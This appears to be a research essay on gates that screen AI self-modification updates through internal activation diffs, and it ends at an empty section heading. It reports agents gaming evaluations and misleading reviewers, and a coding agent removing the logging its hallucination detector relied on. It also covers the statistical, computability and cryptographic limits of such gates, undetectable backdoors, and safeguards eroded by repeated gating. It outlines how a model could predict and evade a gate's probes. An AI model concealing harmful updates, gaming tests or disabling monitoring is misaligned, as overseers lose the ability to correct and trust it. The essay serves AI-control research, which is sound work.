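Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. "Leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share had been about 1% or less in February according to Mint, or in March according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous, which would include deploying a solution without human involvement.

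That figure covers all research work, so it doesn't show how often Claude decides what its successors train on. An internal Anthropic test may be a better indication. It measured whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects, and choosing training methods and data involves many such decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

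In a more direct example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and saw one another's results.

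For all ten problems, the top method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems where experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method also beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and each winning agent method was the best of about 150.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten chosen problems. The experiment shows that a model can choose data that substantially changes a stronger model, although this was not strictly self-modification because one Claude model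 was training another.

The agents in the main experiments did not approve their own updates. One monitor checked each method's code against rules, such as a ban on using test data. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. A separate program then scored the trained model and rejected any method whose exact code had not passed review. A developer could add an internal diff at the same point.

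Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. An internal-diff gate could be exploited in the same way, because crosscoders trained from different random starting points can give different results for the same update. The gate should return the original result when an update is resubmitted.

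### What deliberate concealment would need

To hide a harmful update from an internal-diff gate on purpose, a model would need four things:

- a motive to hide it
- knowledge of what the gate reads
- a way to predict how the update will change those readings
- enough authority over the update to carry out its plan

The evidence for a motive is indirect. In eight of the 39 confirmed cases, Chen and colleagues' agents tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that the rules banned. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, once removed logging that its hallucination detector relied on. The aim in both examples seems to have been a better score, not the protection of a harmful trait, and neither involved activations. But a better score could be motive enough, because an agent whose success depends on getting updates accepted has a reason to make them look benign,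 whatever they contain. The eight cases are only those the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A developer can partly control what a model knows about the gate. Chen and colleagues told their agents the rules and the names of the tests they were optimising for, but never mentioned the final test and used the operating system to keep its data out of reach. A developer could protect a gate's probes and labelled examples in the same way. Hiding the general method would be much harder, because the agents can search the web and researchers publish their work on probes and diffs. In the fixed-sentence experiments, Baldelli and colleagues found that explaining the score to a model seldom helped the model change it. That result is less reassuring for updates, because a model that knew which probe the gate used could test candidate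 updates against a copy of that probe.

The ability to predict an update's internal effects has the least direct evidence. None of the neurofeedback or introspection studies asked a model to predict how a proposed dataset would change its activations. Models trained to describe their own weight changes can do so only after the change, and only for familiar kinds of change. The weak results on privileged access suggest that a model could not predict these effects through introspection alone.

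A model with a copy of the weights and some computing power might not need self-knowledge, because it could run the training and record the resulting activations. The relevant research skills have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. Chen and colleagues' agents already trained and tested about 150 candidates per problem, although the candidates were scored on behaviour. The main obstacle may therefore be access to the weights and the probes, which a developer can restrict, rather than limited self-knowledge, which could improve with the next model.

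Models already have some authority over updates. The agents in these experiments chose training methods and data, but other systems decided whether to run and score them. At Anthropic, people supervise the work Claude leads but can inspect only a small part of it. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor screens every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. If nobody has time to examine a proposed update closely, a model might in effect approve its own update without needing permission.

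An experiment like that of Chen and colleagues, with an internal diff added, could compare agents that know about the gate with agents that don't. The small models and 30-minute training runs would make many repetitions practical. If the informed agents' updates scored as more benign on the original probes, but newly fitted probes and behavioural tests showed them to be just as harmful as the uninformed agents' updates, that would be direct evidence of concealment.

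## Mathematical limits on gates that judge proposed updates

A theorem can cover every gate of a given kind, including gates that nobody has built, whereas an experiment can only show how one gate handled particular updates. But a theorem depends on assumptions that real updates may not meet. The theorems relevant to internal-diff gates come from statistics, computability theory and cryptography, and they rule out quite different things.

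### The most a gate can accept on a fixed risk budget

Scrivens sets two conditions for a gate that judges an endless series of updates. Its false acceptance rates must add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance that it never accepts a harmful update. Its acceptance rates for safe updates must add up to infinity, since otherwise the system would eventually stop improving. These conditions conflict if safe and harmful updates can produce the same internal diff, because the gate then gives both the same verdict.

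The effect of overlap is easiest to calculate for a fixed number of updates. Suppose the gate gives each internal diff a single score, with higher scores for diffs that look safer. Harmful updates' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Safe updates' scores follow the same distribution but with mean Δ, so Δ measures how well the score distinguishes the two. The gate accepts any update that scores above a threshold t.

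Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The ceiling follows in four steps:

1. The gate accepts a share Φ(−t) of harmful updates. To hold this at a chosen rate δ, it needs t = −Φ⁻¹(δ).
2. At that threshold it accepts a share Φ(Δ − t) of safe updates, which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ). By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule does better at the same δ.
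3. Suppose the developer allows a total risk budget B over N updates. Each extra bit of risk on one update buys less than the bit before, so the best plan spends the budget evenly, with δ = B/N.
4. Multiplying by N gives the ceiling:

expected number of safe updates accepted ≤ N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

With N = 100 and B = 1, the gate can have a false acceptance rate of at most 1%. At Δ = 1, it then accepts about 9.2% of safe updates (Φ(−2.33 + 1) ≈ 0.092).

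| Separation Δ | Safe updates accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 37 |

At Δ = 0, the gate does no better than accepting 1% of updates at random. The acceptance rates for safe and harmful updates are defined separately, so 9.2 is the number accepted if all 100 updates are safe, and the budget of 1 is the number accepted if all 100 are harmful. If only 5 of the 100 are harmful, a gate with Δ = 1 accepts on average 0.05 harmful updates and 8.8 safe ones, so the budget is stricter than a limit of one harmful update per 100 proposed.

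The ceiling rises slowly as N grows. With B = 1 and Δ = 1, it is 33 for 10,000 updates and 87 for a million. Scrivens also proves that if δ shrinks like 1/n² or any similar power of the step number n, the gate accepts only a finite number of safe updates. He acknowledges that some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), can escape this result. "Impossible" is therefore too strong as a general description, but the conclusion that progress is very slow at a fixed risk is robust if the overlap is large.

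### Obfuscation as a loss of separation

Scrivens's formula suggests a way to measure how much obfuscated activations would weaken a gate, though he does not discuss them. If harmful updates produce diffs that look more like those of safe updates, Δ falls. A drop from 1 to 0.5 cuts the number of safe updates accepted from 9.2 to 3.4 at the same risk.

That calculation assumes that the developer notices the drop and raises the threshold. If the threshold stays where it was, the gate still accepts 9.2% of safe updates, but its false acceptance rate rises. The rate goes from 1% to 3.4% when harmful updates' average score rises from 0 to 0.5, and to 9.2% when they become indistinguishable from safe updates. Obfuscation can therefore make a gate less useful or less safe, and the developer may not know which until a harmful update gets through.

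The probe experiments give a rough idea of the size of this effect. For two bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(Δ/√2), so an AUROC can be converted into a separation. Applied to the harmfulness probes that Fel and colleagues tested after 50 training updates with gradients through the probe, the conversion gives:

| Probe | AUROC | Implied Δ | Safe updates accepted, out of 100 (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
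| Original probe, before training | 0.87 | 1.6 | 23 |
| Original probe, after training | 0.58–0.64 | 0.3–0.5 | 2–3 |
| New linear probe, after training | 0.84–0.86 | 1.4–1.5 | 18–21 |

These probes scored individual answers, so the last column only illustrates what a similar loss would do to a gate.

A gate can also increase the separation Δ by combining more readings. If the readings are independent, separation grows with the square root of their number, so four readings with a separation of 0.5 each have a combined separation of 1. Probes that read the same activations are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

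A single value of Δ can hide a type of harmful update that the gate can't detect. Suppose half of all harmful updates are obvious from the diff and the other half look exactly like safe ones. The AUROC would be 0.75, and under the bell-curve assumption the gate could accept about 8.5% of safe updates while accepting 1% of harmful ones. The actual limit is 2% of safe updates, because the gate would also accept 2% of the harmful updates that look safe, which is 1% of all harmful updates.

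### How well the statistical assumptions fit real updates

Gates that classify simulated robots' updates seem to have very little separation available to them. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured Δ from 0.059 to 0.091 in three such gates. With 100 updates and a budget of 1, these values would allow slightly more than one safe update.

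These updates were random changes to the weights of networks with at most 1,824 parameters. In the main tests, on a simpler robot, the gates used either the weights themselves or 13 summary numbers, such as the size of each weight matrix. An internal-diff gate would instead run a language model on chosen prompts and judge updates produced by training. Its separation could be far larger, but Scrivens did not measure it in either paper.

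Scrivens reports that all 18 classifiers tested on the simpler robot failed. His standard, however, requires the error rates to have a finite sum over an infinite run, and any gate with a constant error rate fails that. In a test on artificial data with Δ = 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe updates and 18.5% of harmful ones, almost exactly what the formula allows. With a stricter threshold, a gate with the same separation could accept 95 of 500 safe updates on a budget of 1. A developer who expects a limited number of updates might consider that good enough.

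Keeping to a budget also requires knowing the false acceptance rate. If a gate rejects 300 harmful test updates in a row, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This holds only if future harmful updates resemble the test ones, which is doubtful when the model chooses its own updates. Scrivens lists the lack of adversarial updates as a limitation of his experiments.

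Working gates account for such uncertainty to different degrees. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a gate that judges changes to a personal agent's prompts using measured averages, with no statistical guarantee. The gate compares the highest risk in any category before and after a change, so it can accept a change that raises the risk in another category.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses an error budget. A frozen language model edits settings in the software around it, and each edit gets a smaller share of the budget than the one before. For example, if the budget were 5% and each share were half the previous one, the tenth edit would get about 0.005%. The gate blocks an edit when the evidence for it is too weak, and it may keep blocking edits indefinitely. The budget limits how often the gate accepts edits that don't improve the agent, so it doesn't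 directly limit harm.

### Proof within a small region around a safe model

Scrivens proposes to avoid the ceiling by proving that every model close enough to a known safe one is also safe. The gate then accepts only updates that stay within that region. If the known model is a margin m from breaking a safety requirement, and behaviour can change by at most L (the Lipschitz constant) for each unit of change in the weights, then any update smaller than r = m/L is safe.

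In one simulation, a robot came no closer than 0.326 units to any obstacle, and L was 44.57, so r was 0.326/44.57 ≈ 0.0073. If L is correct, an update smaller than r can't shift the robot's path by 0.326 units, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in any of the scenarios covered. The gate's false acceptance rate for those scenarios is then zero, and it can still accept safe updates.

Such a gate measures only the distance between the old and new weights, so disguising activations doesn't help a harmful update pass. But it would also reject harmless changes that move the weights a long way, such as the rotation of the two-number network.

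The main drawback is that the region is tiny. Scrivens calculates that for a model the size of Qwen-7B, the region would have room for about two steps of fine-tuning, even when only a small set of added weights can change. To train further, the developer must run a full safety check on the new model and build another region around it.

Finding L is also difficult. Scrivens proved values for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but for language models he estimated L from samples and added a safety factor. An estimate can be too low. A test with a simulated robot arm and obstacles also used estimates, and four of its five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had 6 in 400 checks.

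The guarantee also covers only what the full safety check covers. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps with a safety check of ten adversarial prompts. The gate accepted 158 steps without a full check, and the model passed all 42 full checks. When he repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and was unsafe at the end by that standard. He concludes that the method works with any safety check, but the result also suggests that passing every full check in the first run was weak evidence of safety.

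The final safety score in the second run was 0.98, which looks like 49 passes out of 50 prompts. If so, the score is a pass rate, which jumps whenever one answer changes from pass to fail, and no Lipschitz constant can limit a quantity that jumps. The proof would also need a smoother measure of safety, such as the probability of a refusal.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to estimate L. It gives each weight an interval and calculates the worst output that any combination of weights within the intervals could produce. In the two-number network, the activation (2, 1) and readout weights (1, −1) give an output of 1. If each readout weight can move by up to 0.2, the lowest possible output is 0.8×2 − 1.2×1 = 0.4, so the output stays positive. If each can move by up to 0.4, the lowest is 0.6×2 − 1.4×1 = −0.2, so the output is no longer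 guaranteed to stay positive.

The researchers widen the intervals as far as the requirement allows, then move any proposed update back inside them. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so it would also cover training data that a self-modifying model had chosen. Because the number of test examples is limited, the measured worst-case accuracy must exceed the required accuracy by a margin, which for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points.

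This method becomes less useful as networks get deeper, because uncertainty in the early layers spreads through all the later ones. The early layers may have to stay almost frozen to keep the worst case acceptable. The researchers tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and review classification, and in one of the image tests they updated only the final layer after the first task. These tasks have a clear measure of accuracy, but a developer who wanted to prove that an update doesn't make a model deceptive would first need a mathematical definition of deception, or a test set that could stand in for one.

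### A candidate that contradicts its gate

A different limit applies even to a gate that can read a candidate's entire code. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always returns a verdict can be both sound and complete for programs in general. A sound gate accepts only updates that improve the system, and a complete gate accepts every update that does.

For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

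| Verdict | What the candidate does | Requirement the gate breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Performs badly | Soundness |
| Reject | Performs well | Completeness |

A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The result applies whatever method the gate uses, even if it reads activations as well as answers. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. They go further by showing that the problem remains even if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals.

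Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and gave the right verdict at least two thirds of the time on every update, another program could work through all the possible tosses, take the majority verdict, and always be right. The theorem rules out such a program.

Keeping the gate secret doesn't restore the guarantee either, because the contrary program exists even if no one can write it, though secrecy does make it harder to write. Moser and colleagues treat a hidden gate as a defence against a particular opponent, which weakens as the proposer learns from past verdicts to predict the gate.

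Limiting the evaluation restores the guarantee for a narrower goal. If an improvement means a better result within a fixed number of computing steps, the gate can run every candidate for that many steps and compare the results. A candidate could not finish running the gate inside itself, because the gate takes more steps than any single candidate is allowed.

This success can be misleading over several rounds. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. This can happen even if the program doesn't refer to itself or hide anything. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

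An internal diff on fixed prompts is usually a limited evaluation of this kind, because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and developers cap the length of its answers. The theorem applies more directly to updates to an agent's code, which can run for a long time and might call a copy of the gate.

Developers also don't need a complete gate, because they can tolerate rejecting some good updates. The Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, changes its own code only when it finds a proof that the change is an improvement. A gate like this is sound if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

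In practice, a model could behave badly once accepted, as the contrary program does, without running the gate. If it recognises that it is in deployment, it can infer that the gate accepted it and stop behaving well. An internal diff might catch such a model by finding the mechanism that distinguishes tests from deployment, unless that mechanism is too well hidden.

### When a planted change is too hard to detect

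Whether someone can hide such a mechanism from a defender who sees the whole model is a cryptographic question. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies it as a game. An attacker starts with a function that gives yes-or-no answers. A random draw picks one input as the trigger, and the attacker then chooses a changed function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

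If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of error is roughly proportional to ε, the largest share of inputs on which the changed function may differ from the original, multiplied by the VC dimension of the family that the functions come from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family includes every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the product is one in a million and the defender almost always wins. If ε is one in 1,000, the product is 1 and the defender has no guarantee of winning.

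The defender wins in the first case because a function from a simple family can be learned from samples small enough that they usually miss a very rare exception. The defender learns new functions from such samples of the given function's answers, and these new functions tend to give the original answer on the trigger. If most of them disagree with the given function on an input, the defender rejects that input. A language model with billions of parameters has such a large VC dimension that this guarantee covers only extraordinarily rare triggers.

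When the defender has limited computing power, the result depends on the family of functions. If functions in the family are easy to learn from examples, the defender can still detect the trigger efficiently. For general programs of moderate size, however, Christiano and colleagues prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with a complete description of the function.

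Examining how a function computes its answers sometimes works better than learning from the answers. A decision tree, for example, computes its answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. On uniformly random inputs, a branch that affects only one input in a million must be about 20 questions deep, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The defender can check the depth of the branch that an input reaches in no more time than it takes to run the tree once. This example gives some theoretical support for interpretability, but Christiano and colleagues know of few others. They also describe a logical formula with a planted exception in which every part receives only ordinary-looking inputs, so a search for unusual internal patterns would miss the exception.

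A gate has a harder task than the defender in this game, because it must judge an update before any trigger appears. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in that setting, whoever trains a model can plant changes that no efficient test detects. For certain simple models, this holds even when the test has full access to the weights and training data.

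A developer has some advantages that these defenders lack. The developer can keep the old model, run it alongside the new one, and flag every input on which they disagree. This would expose the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game, but real updates change many answers on purpose, so most disagreements would be harmless. The developer may also have a record of training. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender could easily detect the trigger in their hardest case if they had the secret used to plant it.

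The game also favours the defender by requiring the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It does so because, if the attacker could choose the trigger, a defender who sees only one of the functions could not tell whether it was the original. A self-modifying model would face no such restriction. Christiano and colleagues offer their game as an analogy for a model that behaves well only in training, and they name this difference as the analogy's main flaw.

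### Whether a model could install a hidden change

The hardness results prove that undetectable changes exist, but a self-modifying model would still have to get one into its successor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of function in their proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be hard to understand in a looser sense. Whether a model could make such a change deliberately depends largely on how its choices affect the weights.

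Training data with chosen labels is a poor way to hide a rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger a behaviour. If training on labelled examples installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples. A developer with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. So this kind of training can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

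Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. Under an easy rule, the trigger depended on one secret position in the list. Under a hard rule, it depended on a secret combination of all 16. These are the results with 10,000 trigger examples, where 50% is guessing:

| Rule | Model followed the rule on new lists | Defender recovered the rule |
|---|---|---|
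| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

On the hard rule, the models still scored 82–87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. No configuration produced a behaviour that both worked reliably on new inputs and was one the defender couldn't reconstruct.

The proof assumes that the developer has examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and getting these is the hard part when the behaviour is unknown. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. For behaviours that required one or two specific phrases together, the generated examples worked as well as the true labels. Most runs failed when the behaviour required ten phrases. The tool also had to be given the response that the trigger produced, which a developer looking for an unknown harm may not know.

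Other ways of influencing an update fall outside Kaneko's proof:

| What the model controls | What the theory says about a hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Labels on training examples | A developer with as many labelled examples can recover any rule that training installs |
| Training inputs designed around a secret | The proof doesn't apply, but Kaneko knows of no attack that gains cryptographic protection this way |
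| Random numbers used in training | Undetectable changes are possible in certain simple models |
| The weights themselves | A rule can be present in the weights without being efficiently recoverable |

If developers run the training themselves to protect the gate's probes, they can also remove the most dangerous of these options by generating the random numbers and refusing direct edits to the weights.

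The theorems give little idea of how long it would take a model that can only propose data to find a harmful update that passes the gate. Scrivens's rates describe updates drawn from a fixed distribution, but a model that learns from each verdict would change the distribution. The model also wouldn't need cryptographic protection if it found a kind of change that the gate's probes miss.

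## Whether repeated gating selects for unreadable internals

A gate could make models harder to read even if no model proposed a harmful update. Suppose every update is harmless, but false alarms from the gate's probes block 20% of the updates that leave a model legible and only 10% of those that leave it illegible. Over enough rounds, that difference could make most models illegible.

No published study seems to have run many rounds of weight updates through an internal-diff gate, so nobody has measured whether repeated gating selects for unreadable internals. The available evidence is arithmetic, older results on reused test sets, and recent experiments with gates that test behaviour.

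### When selection takes hold

Gong and colleagues analyse self-improvement in terms of variation, selection and inheritance. For a gate to select for unreadable internals, updates must differ in how readable they leave the model's internals, later versions must inherit those differences, and less readable versions must pass more often. If any of these conditions is missing, internals may still become unreadable, but not because of the gate.

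Suppose a developer runs many copies of a model in parallel, and each copy improves itself separately. A copy and its successors form a lineage. In each round, every lineage proposes one update. The developer drops the lineages that fail and fills their places with copies of those that pass. If 1 lineage in 1,000 is illegible at the start, the ratio of illegible to legible lineages is 1 to 999, and each round multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125:

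ratio after n rounds = (1/999) × 1.125ⁿ

| Rounds | Share of illegible lineages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 3.3% |
| 60 | 54% |
| 90 | 98% |

These figures apply to a large population. In a small one, an early rejection could wipe out the only illegible lineage. A smaller gap between pass rates would also greatly slow the spread. With pass rates of 81% and 80%, illegible lineages would need about 556 rounds, instead of 59, to reach half of the population.

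The illegible share grows because of the copying. If a lineage that failed the gate kept its old version and tried again, the shares would not change. Growth also depends on illegible lineages staying illegible. If later training made 15% of them legible again in each round, their growth factor while rare would be about 1.125 × 0.85 = 0.96, and they would die out. The break-even rate is about 11% per round, and nobody knows whether the rate in real training is higher or lower.

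A single lineage behaves very differently if each proposal is independent of earlier rounds. Suppose 1% of proposals are always illegible. Their share of the accepted updates is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 1.12%

This share is still 1.12% after 60 rounds, because the gate's bias does not affect the next proposal. If one such update is enough to make the model permanently illegible, the chance that this has happened after 60 accepted updates is about 49%. Without the gate's bias it would be 45%, so nearly all of the risk comes from the proposals. A developer whose model became harder to read over 60 rounds should not assume that the gate caused it.

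This changes if the proposer learns from the verdicts. Suppose that after each round the model trains on its accepted proposals, then produces legible and illegible proposals in the same proportions as those accepted. The effect of selection now accumulates across rounds, and the illegible share rises from 1% to about 92% in 60 rounds.

Developers can also carry this preference forward, because they fix the problems a monitor reveals and leave the ones it misses. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) applies this argument to monitors that read a model's written reasoning, including when developers use the results to choose training methods. The roadmap also describes how reasoning could become illegible without a monitor's influence. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have an incentive to penalise length, which could push models towards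 a compressed language that people can't follow. Pressure for efficiency might make internals illegible in a similar way, and a gate that also rewarded efficiency would then favour illegible updates for a reason unrelated to its probes.

### What a proposer can learn from verdicts

Many self-improving agents use a greedy gate, which accepts a candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version on a fixed set of tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes two ways worse candidates pass this gate. Some score higher by chance on a small sample, and others fit the quirks of a task set that the gate has used many times. Early gains can then disappear in later rounds.

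Overfitting to a reused test set can be large even when there is nothing to learn. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that best predicted the label in the training set, keeping only those that the held-out set confirmed. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set.

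Repeated gating could leak information even if the gate returns only a yes or no. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions in which entrants guess hidden labels and see their scores. It describes an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and then submits their majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, a normal approximation gives a final score of about 61%, even though every guess was random. The attack needs to know only whether each guess scored above 50%, so a similar attack could work against a gate with a fixed pass mark.

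Blum and Hardt's remedy reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Random guesses then rarely produce a new score, and the worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. When they applied the method to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings barely changed, because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest that people who only check whether an entry is well above their previous best in effect already follow this rule. A proposer that isn't trying to exploit the test set may therefore do much less damage than the attack.

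Dwork and colleagues bound the damage by counting the different histories of verdicts that a proposer could have seen. Suppose a gate estimates a probe's accuracy from 4,000 labelled examples. For an update chosen without any knowledge of those examples, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than 5 percentage points is at most 2e^(−2 × 0.05² × 4,000), or about 4 in a billion. If the choice depends on 100 earlier verdicts, this bound has to be multiplied by the number of possible histories:

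- With no limit on either verdict, there are 2¹⁰⁰ histories, and the bound becomes useless.
- If at most three of the 100 verdicts can be rejections, there are 166,751 histories, and the bound stays below 0.1%.

The same count applies if acceptances are the rare verdict. Verdicts reveal little when one kind is rare, so a gate can give many more of them if it stops after a few of the rare kind. Without such a limit, a developer could use more examples instead, and about 15,000 would keep the bound below 1% after 100 verdicts.

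Parallel lineages that share one test set make this harder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a competitor holds several accounts under Blum and Hardt's method, the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By that estimate, testing 100 lineages that pool information would take about 100 times as many examples as testing one.

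All these methods protect a gate from a proposer that learns the quirks of one sample, but not from one that has found a kind of harm the probes always miss.

### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

The most detailed study of repeated gating is *Masked Erosion*, from October 2026, which ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. The loops edited the text around a language model, such as its prompts and rules, but never changed its weights, and no gate examined its activations. The study is therefore evidence about how repeated gates fail, but not about whether they make internals unreadable.

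In its main setting, an agent carried out tasks in simulated apps, and its notes sometimes contained another user's login details. Four written safeguards discouraged the agent from using them:

- a label on each note showing who owned it
- an instruction to check noted credentials against the user's own
- an instruction to check the account after logging in
- a general warning to use only the requester's credentials

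The study measured misuse under all 16 combinations of four safeguards. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, there was no misuse when all four were in place. Removing the owner label raised misuse to only 0.8%, because the other safeguards still worked. Misuse rose to 5.8% when the credential check was also removed, to 16.7% after the account check was removed, and to 69.2% after the warning was removed. In this study, a deletion is called masked if the remaining safeguards keep misuse at or below 5%.

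In 393 loops, the edit proposed in each round deleted one safeguard. The gate usually compared the old and new text on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. With so few traps, it would detect a typical masked deletion only about 6% of the time. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the text freely.

Chance alone was enough to remove safeguards. In the main setting, deleting safeguards had almost no effect on how many tasks the agent solved, but a greedy gate accepted 48% of the deletions. Scores for the same text vary slightly between runs, so even an edit that changed nothing would have passed about 36% of the time. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement accepted only 4% of deletions, but it also rejected 92% of edits that truly raised success by 7.5 percentage points.

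The researchers then gave the final text from each loop to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B:

| Gate | Loops that became unsafe with the original model | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Greedy, plus a check of every trap in the batch | 1 of 6 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus a 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus tests with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 4% |
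| Significant improvement required | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The harm audit kept every loop safe with the original model, DeepSeek, but one more deletion would have made five of its six final versions unsafe. Qwen, the weaker model, relied mainly on the owner label, so safeguards that were interchangeable for DeepSeek were not for Qwen. Versions that were safe with DeepSeek showed only a small increase in misuse with two stronger models.

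Requiring a significant improvement failed when a safeguard made the agent less successful. In the second setting, where the agent cleared old entries from a simulated server, one safeguard told it to ask an entry's owner before deleting anything. The researchers controlled the cost of this rule by having the owner not answer on some tasks. These are the loops that became unsafe under the significance test:

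| Success lost because of the safeguards | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | not run | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | not run | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | not run |

Larger batches made the gate better at detecting real gains in task success, and deleting the safeguard produced such a gain. To pass, the new version had to solve at least five tasks that the old one failed, with none lost, because the probability of five heads in five coin tosses is about 3%. If the deletion helps on 15% of tasks, a 20-task batch contains at least five such tasks about 17% of the time, and a 40-task batch about 74% of the time. The 120-task results are less certain because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

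The researchers also ran an unmodified copy of GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times. It kept every credential rule word for word, but in two runs it rewrote the notes template to include an instruction for the agent to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules with these templates. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 trials with one template and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 under the original text. A check that the safety rules were still present would have found nothing wrong.

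Most loops proposed a deletion in every round, so the results don't show how often real optimisers remove safeguards. In several other test environments, strong models avoided the harm without any written safeguard. Only 113 of the 177 predictions registered in advance were fully correct.

An internal-diff gate could lose redundancy in much the same way. Suppose probes at four layers can all detect deception, and an update makes one of them useless. A gate that checks only whether deception is still detectable somewhere would accept the update. It could then accept two more like it, leaving only one working probe, because deception would still be detectable after each update.

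Safeguards in weights are also harder to protect than safeguards in text, which a developer can read and lock. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates both a model's weights and the code around it. After a weight update, the model began rounding estimated counts to whole, non-negative numbers, a step that no code edit had introduced. The change was useful, but it shows that a weight update can alter what a model does without changing any text a developer could have locked.

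### How small accepted changes add up

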